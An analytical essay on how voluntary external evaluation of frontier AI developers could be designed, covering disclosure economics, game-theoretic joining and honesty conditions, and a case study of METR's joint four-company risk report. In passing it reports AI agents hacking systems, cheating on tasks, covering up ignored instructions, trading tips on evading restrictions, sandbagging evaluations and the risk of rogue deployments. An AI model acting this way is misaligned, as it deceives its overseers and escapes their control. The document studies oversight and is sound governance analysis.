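# Designing voluntary external evaluation of frontier AI that developers will join

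## What external evaluation asks of a developer

External evaluation of frontier AI is the testing of a model, or the review of its developer's safety practices, by people the developer does not employ. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and Meta. Evaluators may be nonprofits, companies or government institutes, and they generally have no right to access. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators but does not require it, and no law elsewhere requires it either, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Developers therefore decide whether to give evaluators access, how much to give, and for how long.

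### What an evaluator examines

Evaluators who measure *capabilities* test what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it, such as break into a company's network or talk an amateur through making a pathogen. Those who test *safeguards* try to get past the developer's protections against misuse, such as refusals, filters or monitoring. Evaluations of *behaviour* examine what the model does of its own accord, for instance whether it lies or goes outside its assigned task. Evaluations of *company practice* check whether the developer runs the tests that its published policy promises and reports what goes wrong.

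A positive capability result is hard to dispute because the model has completed the task, but a negative one may mean only that the evaluator ran out of time or skill. How a model tends to behave is harder to establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to generalise from a test to other settings. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models without the models suspecting that they are being watched. Mallen still thinks the evidence is strong enough to conclude that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a distant goal.

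A model's answers reveal little about its developer's practices. Questioning a chatbot, however extensively, will not show whether the developer skipped a safety review.

### How far in the evaluator gets

The shallowest access is to the public product, which anyone with an account can query, but even this has led to serious findings. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) covers an October 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a commercial model. Speakers wanted legal "safe harbors" for researchers who do this work, because they may face liability for probing a product uninvited.

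Evaluators can learn little from the public product about the next model, or about what the current one could do without its safeguards. If a model refuses questions about pathogens, for example, it is hard to tell how much it knows about them. The developer therefore has to give evaluators an unreleased version, sometimes with the refusals removed, and enough time to test it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release in 2026. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit that schedule, but got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

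Deeper access covers the training materials: source code, training data, the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages). Checkpoints let an evaluator look for the point in training when an unwanted behavior began, while the finished model shows only that the behavior exists.

The deepest access includes the company's incident reports, monitoring logs, internal chat and engineers. An *embedded evaluator* has staff who work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. An outsider working from documents has to know already which ones to ask for. Employees "help you find your blind spots", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

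### What the developer knows and what it risks

All of this access is meant to reveal the developer's private information, meaning what it knows about its models, incidents and practices that the evaluator does not. Developers publish a good deal. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

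The omissions can be large. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, had hacked Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI software. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board for tips on evading restrictions. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether there is anything to disclose. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and in the meantime it was unclear whether the company had done any safety testing, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

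The risk of external evaluation that developers stress most is the loss of trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary knowledge to rivals. Remedies under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable but also convenient for developers, because the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a risk. If a developer has the right to redact specified information from the evaluator's report, the same redaction can therefore protect a trade secret and hide a finding.

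Bad findings themselves harm a developer, and they do more harm to companies that hope to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars. Evaluation can also delay a release. If SecureBio had taken the 20 business days of the AEF-1 standard instead of the four it took, and OpenAI had waited for the evaluation to finish before releasing Astra, the release would have slipped by more than three weeks.

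External evaluation also creates legal exposure. A regulator or plaintiff may demand to see a written finding that a safeguard failed, and the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic withholds legally privileged material even from the evaluator to which it has given the most access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

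### What it may gain

The most obvious benefit of external evaluation is expertise. Few companies employ all the experts they need on subjects such as how pathogens spread or how power grids fail, and outsiders think of tests that insiders do not. OpenAI's own testing failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Transformer suggested that outside experts might have caught it, which is a reasonable guess.

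Credibility is worth more to a developer and is harder to get, because people discount a company's praise of itself. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote in September 2026 that the public deserved confidence in how AI companies behave and that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). A good reputation also helps with hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claimed that many recruits had chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that once a few of them told the companies they had turned down, those companies became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would reward evaluation without any law. This mechanism works only as long as people believe the evaluator could have published unfavorable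 findings.

The third incentive is legal relief, which so far is mostly a proposal. The nonprofit Fathom has pushed for legislation under which a government would approve private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify developers. Certified developers would usually get some legal protection in return.

### The seller, the surveyor and the cellar

A house seller faces much the same decision when she knows that her cellar floods and a buyer asks to send in a surveyor. She can refuse and still sell, either to this buyer at a lower price or to another who asks fewer questions. Her *outside option* is what she would get from that sale. She will agree to the survey only if she expects to do at least as well as she would without it. This is the *joining condition*, which economists call the participation constraint.

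Once the surveyor is in the house, the seller can hand over the cellar key, or she can withhold it and push a wardrobe in front of the damp patch. The *honesty condition* (economists call it the incentive constraint) holds if she does better by handing over the key. That might be because the surveyor would otherwise write "no access to cellar" in the report and the buyer would assume the worst, or because a court would later make her pay for concealment.

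Terms that make an external evaluation more informative tend to make developers less willing to join. Developers will readily accept an evaluation with narrow access, but it won't reveal problems in the parts of the system it doesn't cover. Deeper access produces a more useful report, but the developers with the most to hide are likely to refuse it. Much then depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. If all its customers insist on an evaluation, refusing strongly suggests that it has something to hide, but if few ask for one, the developer can set the terms.

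Frontier developers have mostly been in the position of sellers in the second town. They "have all the bargaining power", Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR. Their customers may also have less reason than a house buyer to insist on an inspection. A flooded cellar is the buyer's problem, but the harm from a dangerous model may fall on people who never bought anything.

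Before the embedded programmes of 2026 existed, a staff member at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit and the best-known evaluator of frontier models, complained of the same imbalance in an online exchange. The staff member conceded that METR could not promise thorough evaluations to all the top developers at short notice, but wrote that developers' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck. This was especially true of work that would take little of METR's time, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or placing a single observer inside a company. METR wanted access, so it had a reason to say this. But if developers were passing up even this kind of help, a shortage of evaluators cannot have been the main obstacle, and the joining condition from the house sale example was not being met.

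### From August 2024 to November 2026

- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, that let it test their models before and after release.
- October 2024: Lama Ahmad of OpenAI sorts the company's outside work into red teaming (simulated attack) by invited experts, specialist assessments by bodies such as government safety institutes, and independent research, as Stanford HAI recorded.
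- Spring 2025: disclosure slips. Google publishes its Gemini 2.5 Pro results late, and OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a system card, the customary report on a new model's testing.
- June 2026: Amodei calls for mandatory testing for risks that include cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, in an essay covered by Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).
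- July and August 2026: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood Research document it from outside.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei pledges to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman promises to match him.
- Mid-September 2026: Anthropic names the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator.
- 29 September 2026: executives of six companies sign a voluntary White House accord that includes work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".
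- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces that six METR employees have access close to that of its own risk-assessment teams.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements for a first round of embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as recounted by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### The two pledges

People have measured later developments against the wording of the September pledges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors from the regulator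 sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He also called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same, which would remove his rivals' option of staying out.

According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he said employee-like access meant a desk, a badge, a company laptop, direct contact with staff, and permissions comparable to those of the internal risk teams. Evaluators would have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

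Altman replied on X the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI too would give outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like access" and would have more to share soon, according to Acessa's *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026). Some days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" in what they publish.

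These phrases leave room for hard negotiation. "Without editorial control" makes clear that the developer gives something up, while a company could claim to respect "editorial independence" and still keep a broad right to redact. Neither phrase settles who decides what counts as sensitive. "Employee-like" is also ambiguous, since an ordinary employee may see a great deal and publish none of it.

Reuters, citing people with knowledge of the negotiations that followed, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. Within days Anthropic softened its position, and METR got its desks there. In November, Von Arx objected that only two of the four assessors at OpenAI seemed free to talk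 to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

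## When joining pays and when honesty pays

For more than forty years, economists have studied bargains like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic struck with evaluators in the autumn of 2026, mostly in markets such as diamonds, hospital care and company shares. Their starting point is that if a test is free and everyone trusts it, every developer except the worst should want to take it, so no law is necessary.

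### Why refusing should look bad

Suppose that developers' safety ranges evenly from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), and that customers pay each developer a price equal to the safety they expect of it. Customers cannot observe safety, so without a test they pay every developer the average, 0.5. Then a free test that reveals safety appears, and at first only developers above 0.9 take it. The others average 0.45, so that is what customers pay them. A developer at 0.8 would receive 0.8 if it took the test, so it does, as does every other developer above 0.45. The remaining group averages 0.225, and its upper half has the same reason to take the test. This continues until every developer except the worst has taken it.

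Economists call this *unravelling*. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) credits the result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published it in 1981. Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, prove that no other outcome is stable. If some developers stay silent, customers pay each of them the average value of the silent group. The best developer in that group is worth more than the average, so it does better by disclosing.

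Unravelling does not require competition. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller cannot lie, but can be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If the label is blank, they should conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the disclosure, so the seller may as well disclose everything.

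Careful readers would treat evaluation reports the same way. If a developer announces that outside experts tested its model for biological risks but gives no results, readers should assume the worst results that fit the announcement. They should also assume that a redacted paragraph contained the most damaging material the contract let the developer remove. A redaction right would then do little for a developer except protect real trade secrets, and a developer that pushes hard for a broad one presumably expects readers to be less skeptical.

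Grossman's result holds only for claims that a third party can easily check. A claim about the number of oranges in a box meets this condition, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not, because nobody can say precisely what "best" means. "Our model is safe" has the same problem, whereas a claim about how many hacking tasks a model completed from a known list is easy to check.

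### A test that costs something

In *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), Jovanovic dropped the assumption that disclosure is free, as did Robert Verrecchia a year later. A firm may have to pay to verify the information, or may be harmed when rivals see it. An AI developer would also face delay and legal exposure.

On the same scale from 0 to 1, let the test cost each developer an amount *c*. A developer of quality *q* gets *q* − *c* if it takes the test, and the average of the untested group if it doesn't. Some developer, at a threshold *T*, is indifferent. Everyone below *T* stays out, and that group averages *T*/2, so:

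*T* − *c* = *T*/2, and therefore *T* = 2*c*.

If the test costs 0.2, developers with quality below 0.4 don't take it. A developer at 0.5 nets 0.3 from the test, more than the 0.2 that customers pay for an untested model, while a developer at 0.3 would net only 0.1. If the test costs 0.5, the threshold rises to 1 and nobody takes it, because even a perfect developer would spend 0.5 to raise its price from 0.5 to 1. Smith's general rule is that disclosure stops once the cost is at least the gap between the best quality and the average.

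The cost of the test also makes a refusal harder to interpret. When the test is free, only the worst developer has a reason to refuse. At a cost of 0.2, two in five developers refuse, and customers pay a developer at 0.39 the same as one at 0.01.

Lowering the cost of tests should therefore bring in more developers. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's findings that the threshold rises with the cost and falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. For AI these effects conflict, because evaluators usually get more precise results through deeper access, which also costs the developer more. The theory alone cannot predict whether deeper access would attract or deter developers.

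A common criticism of these models is that they assume every firm has the same amount to lose by joining. In AI, the developers with the worst incident records probably have the most legal exposure, which would keep out the companies that customers most need to know about. The developer with the most advanced training methods has the most to lose from a leak and might stay out even with an excellent safety record.

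The industry as a whole loses money on the test. When the test costs 0.2, 60% of developers take it, so the industry spends an average of 0.12 per developer, while the average price stays at 0.5. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce too much disclosure and that governments should subsidise sales made without disclosure, though he warned that this seems to depend on sellers being unable to misrepresent quality. His advice is hard to apply to AI because prices don't reflect what a test saves people outside the sale.

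### Where the argument breaks for AI

Unravelling only works if customers notice when a developer stays silent. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate in private, so when a developer has no report to show, outsiders may not know whether it refused a test or was never offered one. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model of a similar problem, some firms have no news to disclose and cannot prove it, so outsiders cannot tell them apart from firms that are hiding bad news.

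Smith's version of the model gives an estimate of how much cover they get. If the test is free but outsiders believe that one developer in five never had the chance to take it, any developer that did have the chance and is below about 0.31 does better by keeping quiet. The cut-off rises to about 0.41 if outsiders believe this of one developer in two. Evaluators could remove most of this cover by publishing which developers they approached and how each one answered, unless confidentiality terms forbid it.

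The theory also assumes that sellers know their own quality. Frontier developers often don't, which is one reason to bring in outside experts. A developer with no idea how its model will do expects 0.5 with or without a test, so a test costing 0.2 leaves it 0.2 worse off on average. If every developer is equally ignorant, refusing a test is not suspicious. A developer would be more willing to be tested if it could see the result before deciding whether to publish, but then outsiders would see mostly good results. Evaluators therefore need a commitment, made before testing starts, that the result will be published.

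A legal duty to publish might not solve this. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which sellers gather less information if they must disclose what they find. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. An AI developer under a similar duty might avoid testing for the capabilities that worry it most.

A dangerous capability may also be a selling point. The basic theory puts quality on a single scale and assumes everyone agrees which end is better. But a model that can find holes in software is valuable to both security companies and thieves, and its developer may want customers, but not regulators, to see a high score. Smith cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a firm may disclose only moderate values, because very good news would prompt another party to act against it. By analogy, an AI developer might publish results strong enough to impress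 customers but not to alarm a government.

Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A relatively safe AI developer might likewise stay quiet if its report would make customers more worried about AI in general. It may also fear setting a precedent, because a company that publishes a good result this year will find it harder to explain why it has nothing to publish next year.

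### Both conditions as formulas

Developers can also join and then cheat. They could withhold incident reports or logs that the agreement covers, or hand over a checkpoint that behaves differently from the model they will release. They could also train the model to do well on the evaluator's questions without making it safer in general.

An informal model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026 covers both decisions. Its author, who reports no formal training in game theory, wrote it about a global governance agreement, but the same terms fit an evaluation scheme:

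- *V* is the value of membership, such as credibility or legal relief.
- *C* is the cost of following the rules.
- *G* is the additional gain from secretly breaking them.
- *H* is the cost of hiding the violation.
- *F* is the penalty, in fines or lost business.
- *d* is the probability that a cheating developer suffers the penalty.
- *e* is the probability that an honest developer suffers it by mistake.
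- *U* is the outside option, which the author sets at zero.

An honest member gets *V* − *C* − *eF*. A cheating member gets *V* + *G* − *H* − *dF*, because it also avoids the cost of following the rules. This gives two conditions:

Joining condition: *V* − *C* − *eF* > *U*

Honesty condition: (*d* − *e*)*F* > *G* + *C* − *H*

The paper's illustrative values are 0.48 for *V*, 0.20 for *C*, 0.35 for *G*, 0.10 for *H*, 0.50 for *d* and 0.06 for *e*. With these values, the penalty must exceed 1.02 to deter cheating and stay below 4.67 to keep honest developers in. At a penalty of 1, cheating yields slightly more than honesty. At a penalty of 5, an honest developer expects to lose 0.30 to mistaken penalties, more than the 0.28 that membership is worth after costs. With other values, the minimum can exceed the maximum, in which case no penalty works.

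The same formulas show what happens to this range when one term changes:

| Change | Minimum penalty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Author's values | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Probability of catching cheats rises from 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.65 | 4.67 |
| Probability of mistaken penalties falls from 0.06 to 0.03 | 0.96 | 9.33 |
| Gain from cheating rises from 0.35 to 0.525 | 1.42 | 4.67 |
| Cost of following the rules rises from 0.20 to 0.30 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
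| Outside option rises from 0 to 0.10 | 1.02 | 3.00 |

### Better detection or larger penalties

Larger penalties deter cheating, but they also discourage honest developers from joining, because evaluators sometimes penalize them by mistake. In the central case, the penalty is 1.46. Raising it by half reduces an honest developer's gain from joining from 0.19 to 0.15. Raising the probability of catching cheats by half instead gives developers a slightly stronger reason to be honest and leaves the gain from joining at 0.19, as long as mistaken penalties don't become more common too.

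Evaluators can often detect more cheating with deeper access, but that access also burdens honest developers. If better detection raised the cost of following the rules from 0.20 to 0.30, the gain from joining would fall to 0.09, less than under the larger penalty. The best methods would catch cheating without adding to that burden. For example, evaluators could rerun part of a test on the released model and compare the answers with those of the checkpoint they received. They could also check a developer's incident records against reports from the companies its agents had attacked.

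A voluntary scheme may not be able to impose a penalty of 1.02. Nonprofit evaluators cannot fine anyone. They can end the arrangement, but the developer then loses at most the value of membership, which is only 0.48 here. With a penalty that small, evaluators would have to catch practically every cheat. The rest of the penalty has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from courts that punish misleading statements or from customers who leave. The evaluator could also add to the penalty by stating publicly that the developer obstructed the evaluation, but only if the contract allows it.

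The outside option matters as much as the penalty. The disclosure models suggest that its value depends on how customers interpret a refusal to join, so setting it at zero is a convenient simplification. If customers assume the worst, the outside option could be negative, and the scheme could impose a larger penalty without losing honest members.

Membership may also be worth more when rivals join. In the forum model, its value rises with the share of frontier AI capacity inside the scheme. At the central penalty, honest participation is worthwhile only once more than 36% of that capacity has joined, so no developer wants to join first. This supports Amodei's request that governments require his rivals to admit evaluators. But Anthropic did join first, and the model probably understates what a company gains in reputation and recruitment from being early, because it gives membership no value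 when nobody else has joined.

### Evaluators who know less than developers

Developers often have private tests that evaluators have never seen, and they may know about problems that evaluators' questions don't cover. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a game. The evaluator wants a model that performs well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks, while the developer wants the highest published score.

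If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee the best result for society if it omits some important tasks. Even if the individual questions are secret, a developer that knows the type of task can still train narrowly for it.

One proposal is to draw the tasks at random from a private collection. The developer doesn't know what the collection contains, so it trains for everything it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. This works better if the developer overestimates how much the evaluator knows, because a developer that correctly guesses the evaluator's blind spots can still neglect them.

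Secrecy fades because each round reveals some tasks, and the developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Using fewer tasks slows this learning but makes scores noisier. The remedy is to keep correcting the task collection, for example by adding tasks after users report failures that the tests missed. In simulations built from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the developer's advantage kept growing when the evaluator made no corrections, but peaked and then declined when it did. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

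The developer in this game cannot refuse to take part, so the paper doesn't address joining. But noisy scores could make joining less attractive. If developers are penalized for bad scores, and each score is based on a few randomly chosen tasks, honest developers will be penalized by mistake more often. In the formulas above, that raises *e*, which lowers the maximum penalty and raises the minimum.

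The game also assumes that a higher score is better for everyone. That fits tests of safeguards, where a developer that doesn't know which attacks are coming has reason to defend against many. It fits tests of dangerous capabilities less well, because a developer may prefer a low score. Choosing questions at random doesn't help much if the model can do badly on all of them.

### When the score decides what happens next

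The incentive to score badly depends on what people do with the score. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) analyses an AI agent that can perform below its real capability on an evaluation (sandbagging). The agent can't perform above its capability, and it incurs a penalty that grows the further it falls short. But it values being deployed, and a higher revealed score makes deployment less likely.

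If the score has no effect on deployment, the agent performs at its full capability. Otherwise it underperforms, and the shortfall grows with how much it values deployment, how likely the score is to be revealed, and how strongly a revealed score affects the decision. Suppose an agent has a capability of 0.8 and values deployment at 1, and each 0.1 of revealed score cuts the chance of deployment by three percentage points. Ignoring discounting, the agent scores 0.8 if the score is never revealed, 0.65 if it is revealed half the time, and 0.5 if it is always revealed. The test measures performance accurately in all three cases, so the lower scores result from the agent's underperformance.

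In Tian's model the shortfall is the same for every agent whose score stays above zero, so an evaluator that knew the agents' stakes could add it back. Real evaluators rarely know enough to do that.

Tian's result concerns an AI agent, so applying it to developers is an inference, but the incentive looks similar. If a high score on a dangerous capability would delay a release, the developer has a reason to submit a weaker checkpoint or give the evaluator poor tools. Unlike Tian's agent, the developer may also want a high score to show customers, and it has employees who might expose the deception, so it could understate the capability less than the agent would, or even overstate it.

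When a developer has a reason to score low, making a release depend on the result raises its gain from cheating. In the forum model, increasing that gain by half raises the minimum penalty needed to keep the developer honest from 1.02 to 1.42. A scheme that can hold back a release therefore needs a heavier penalty for cheating than one whose reports nobody acts on.

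## Four developers assessed together by METR

In early 2026, METR assessed four rival developers together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models. METR published its public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on 19 May. The report examines the risk that AI agents used for the companies' own work might start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it running if the company had made a serious effort to find it and shut it down.

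METR took no payment for the work and could not penalise a company that refused, so it had to offer terms that all four developers would accept.

### From private reports to a public one

METR had the basic design before the assessment began. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The process went as follows:

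1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was progressing.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. It could remove details or make them anonymous. Until it had approved something, it could also leave for any reason, and METR would not disclose that it had ever taken part.
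4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. This was a notice and not a request for approval, though METR did make small corrections and additions in response to comments.

The companies therefore controlled their own evidence but not METR's conclusions. In a thread reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that participants "had no editorial control". That was a real concession, because some earlier arrangements required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. Control over the evidence still matters a good deal, since readers can more easily dismiss a finding that has no example behind it.

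METR could check some of what the companies told it by running its own tests on their models, but it had to take other information largely on trust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this included incidents that companies reported privately and statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If a company had left out its worst incident, METR probably would not have found out. Reuters reported that METR proposed in October that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. Such interviews would make an omission like this riskier.

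The assessment was not tied to any product launch, which made joining easier because no company had to delay a release while METR worked. Companies also had less reason to hand over a weak model, since no release depended on the scores. The drawback is that a bad finding would not stop a release either.

METR's summary gives no dates for the recruitment or the contracts. The plan was written by November 2025 and the assessment window opened on 16 February 2026, so there were only a few months for recruitment unless talks started earlier. The window closed on 16 March, and the report came out 64 days later. Excluding the week's notice at the end, the private reports, approvals, redactions and writing took about eight weeks in total. That is a long time for this subject, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

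A joint assessment also gives one evaluator access to the secrets of four competitors. Developers later discussed a ban on working at two companies at once, which would make this design very hard to run. The day after the window opened, METR published an account of how it protects confidential information, according to its *Updates*. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer deciding whether to join would want to know about both incidents.

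### What the redaction statement certifies

The report opens with a redaction statement certifying that, except where the text notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

This gave readers a reason not to assume the worst about a redacted passage, because METR had seen the missing material and vouched that it would not change their overall understanding. A company could then protect a trade secret without appearing to hide a serious problem.

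The assurance is limited. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective call. Companies removed a number of details that supported the main claims, and METR did not mark those redactions. A company could also remove a very embarrassing detail without METR noting it, if the detail had little to do with rogue deployments. And the assurance covers only what METR saw, not information a company never shared.

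METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected both the terms it offered and how hard it fought over redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. Dropping a claim you cannot defend is ordinary care, but outsiders cannot check how METR decided which claims to drop. METR stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

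Some evidence suggests that METR would have spoken up if a redaction had mattered. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's November report on Anthropic, in which METR stated that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". An evaluator's favorable statements about redactions are more believable when it sometimes issues unfavorable ones.

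### Which findings name a company

METR's main conclusion covers all four companies together, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It also pooled some more specific findings, so they don't show which company is most worrying. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that calls on Congress to make such assessments mandatory, reports that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of its agents' actions, and that agents had cheated in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks.

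Much of the supporting evidence does name companies. According to Secure AI Now, the report quotes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on how heavily their staff rely on AI, though each company could redact its own appendix. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then covered this up, and an Anthropic agent that cheated even though a programmer had told it not to. Both accounts mention Meta only as a participant.

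Anthropic also received pointed criticism of the systems it uses to monitor its agents from a METR researcher who had spent three weeks testing them from inside the company. An Anthropic employee had set up that exercise separately from the joint assessment, and METR had already published an account of it in March. Anthropic volunteered for more scrutiny than the other three developers and received more specific criticism as a result, which does little to encourage developers to grant deep access.

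The report's count of 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour has a similar problem. METR drew them from companies' published reports, private disclosures and its own tests. A company that looks hard for misbehaviour and reports what it finds adds more to the total than one with poor records, so ranking companies by number of incidents would make the candid ones look worse. Pooling the incidents into one total avoids this, but it also shields careless companies.

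### Did pooling bring them in?

Pooling the results might have attracted the four developers by spreading the embarrassment of a bad finding among them. Suppose their safety levels are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and customers pay each developer an amount equal to the safety they expect of it. If a report gives each developer's result, the developers receive those amounts. If it gives only the average, each receives 0.6, which doubles the worst developer's price and cuts the best developer's by a third.

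Pooling also weakens the reward for fixing problems. If the worst developer improves from 0.3 to 0.7, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so the developer gains 0.1 instead of the 0.4 it would have gained under its own name.

So pooling can explain why a developer that expected to do badly would join, but it makes the exercise less attractive to the safest developer, which would rather have its own report. A developer can have both, though. While the joint assessment was under way or being prepared for publication, METR also reviewed two of Anthropic's own risk reports and published those reviews separately.

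The terms fit this explanation fairly well. METR planned from the start to combine the results, avoided comparisons and let companies make information anonymous. Pooling gave the companies some cover, although OpenAI and Anthropic were still named. But METR has described what it offered, not why the companies accepted, so the evidence does not show that they joined because of that cover.

### Did anyone notice who was missing?

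Each company may also have joined because it did not want to be the one left out. But METR offered to let companies withdraw without public disclosure, and its summary names only those that finished.

Several large developers are missing from the joint report, including Amazon, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR's *Featured Research* lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, and xAI among those that have given it access to models. METR has also tested DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models without the companies' involvement, but those tests do not reveal how the companies use AI internally. Readers cannot tell whether xAI refused, left halfway through or was never invited, so a developer risks little by staying silent.

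By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows which developers did not participate. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of experts grade nine developers whether they cooperated or not. The index named the developers that answered its survey and included answering as part of the assessment. METR's four participants and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

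The five companies that answered also got the five highest scores. This is consistent with unravelling but is weak evidence for it, because answering could itself raise a company's score and Z.ai scored only slightly higher than Alibaba Cloud (0.88 to 0.87). It matters more that four of the nine did not answer, even though the institute would name them and a survey takes far less effort than giving access to internal models. Being named may put some pressure on companies, but evidently not enough to make all of them take part.

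### What the silent exit was worth

Being able to exit gives a developer a better reason to join than the fear of being absent. The developer in the earlier example has no idea how well it will do on the scale from 0 to 1. If METR will publish whatever it finds, that developer expects 0.5 whether it joins or not, so even a small drawback to joining would put it off.

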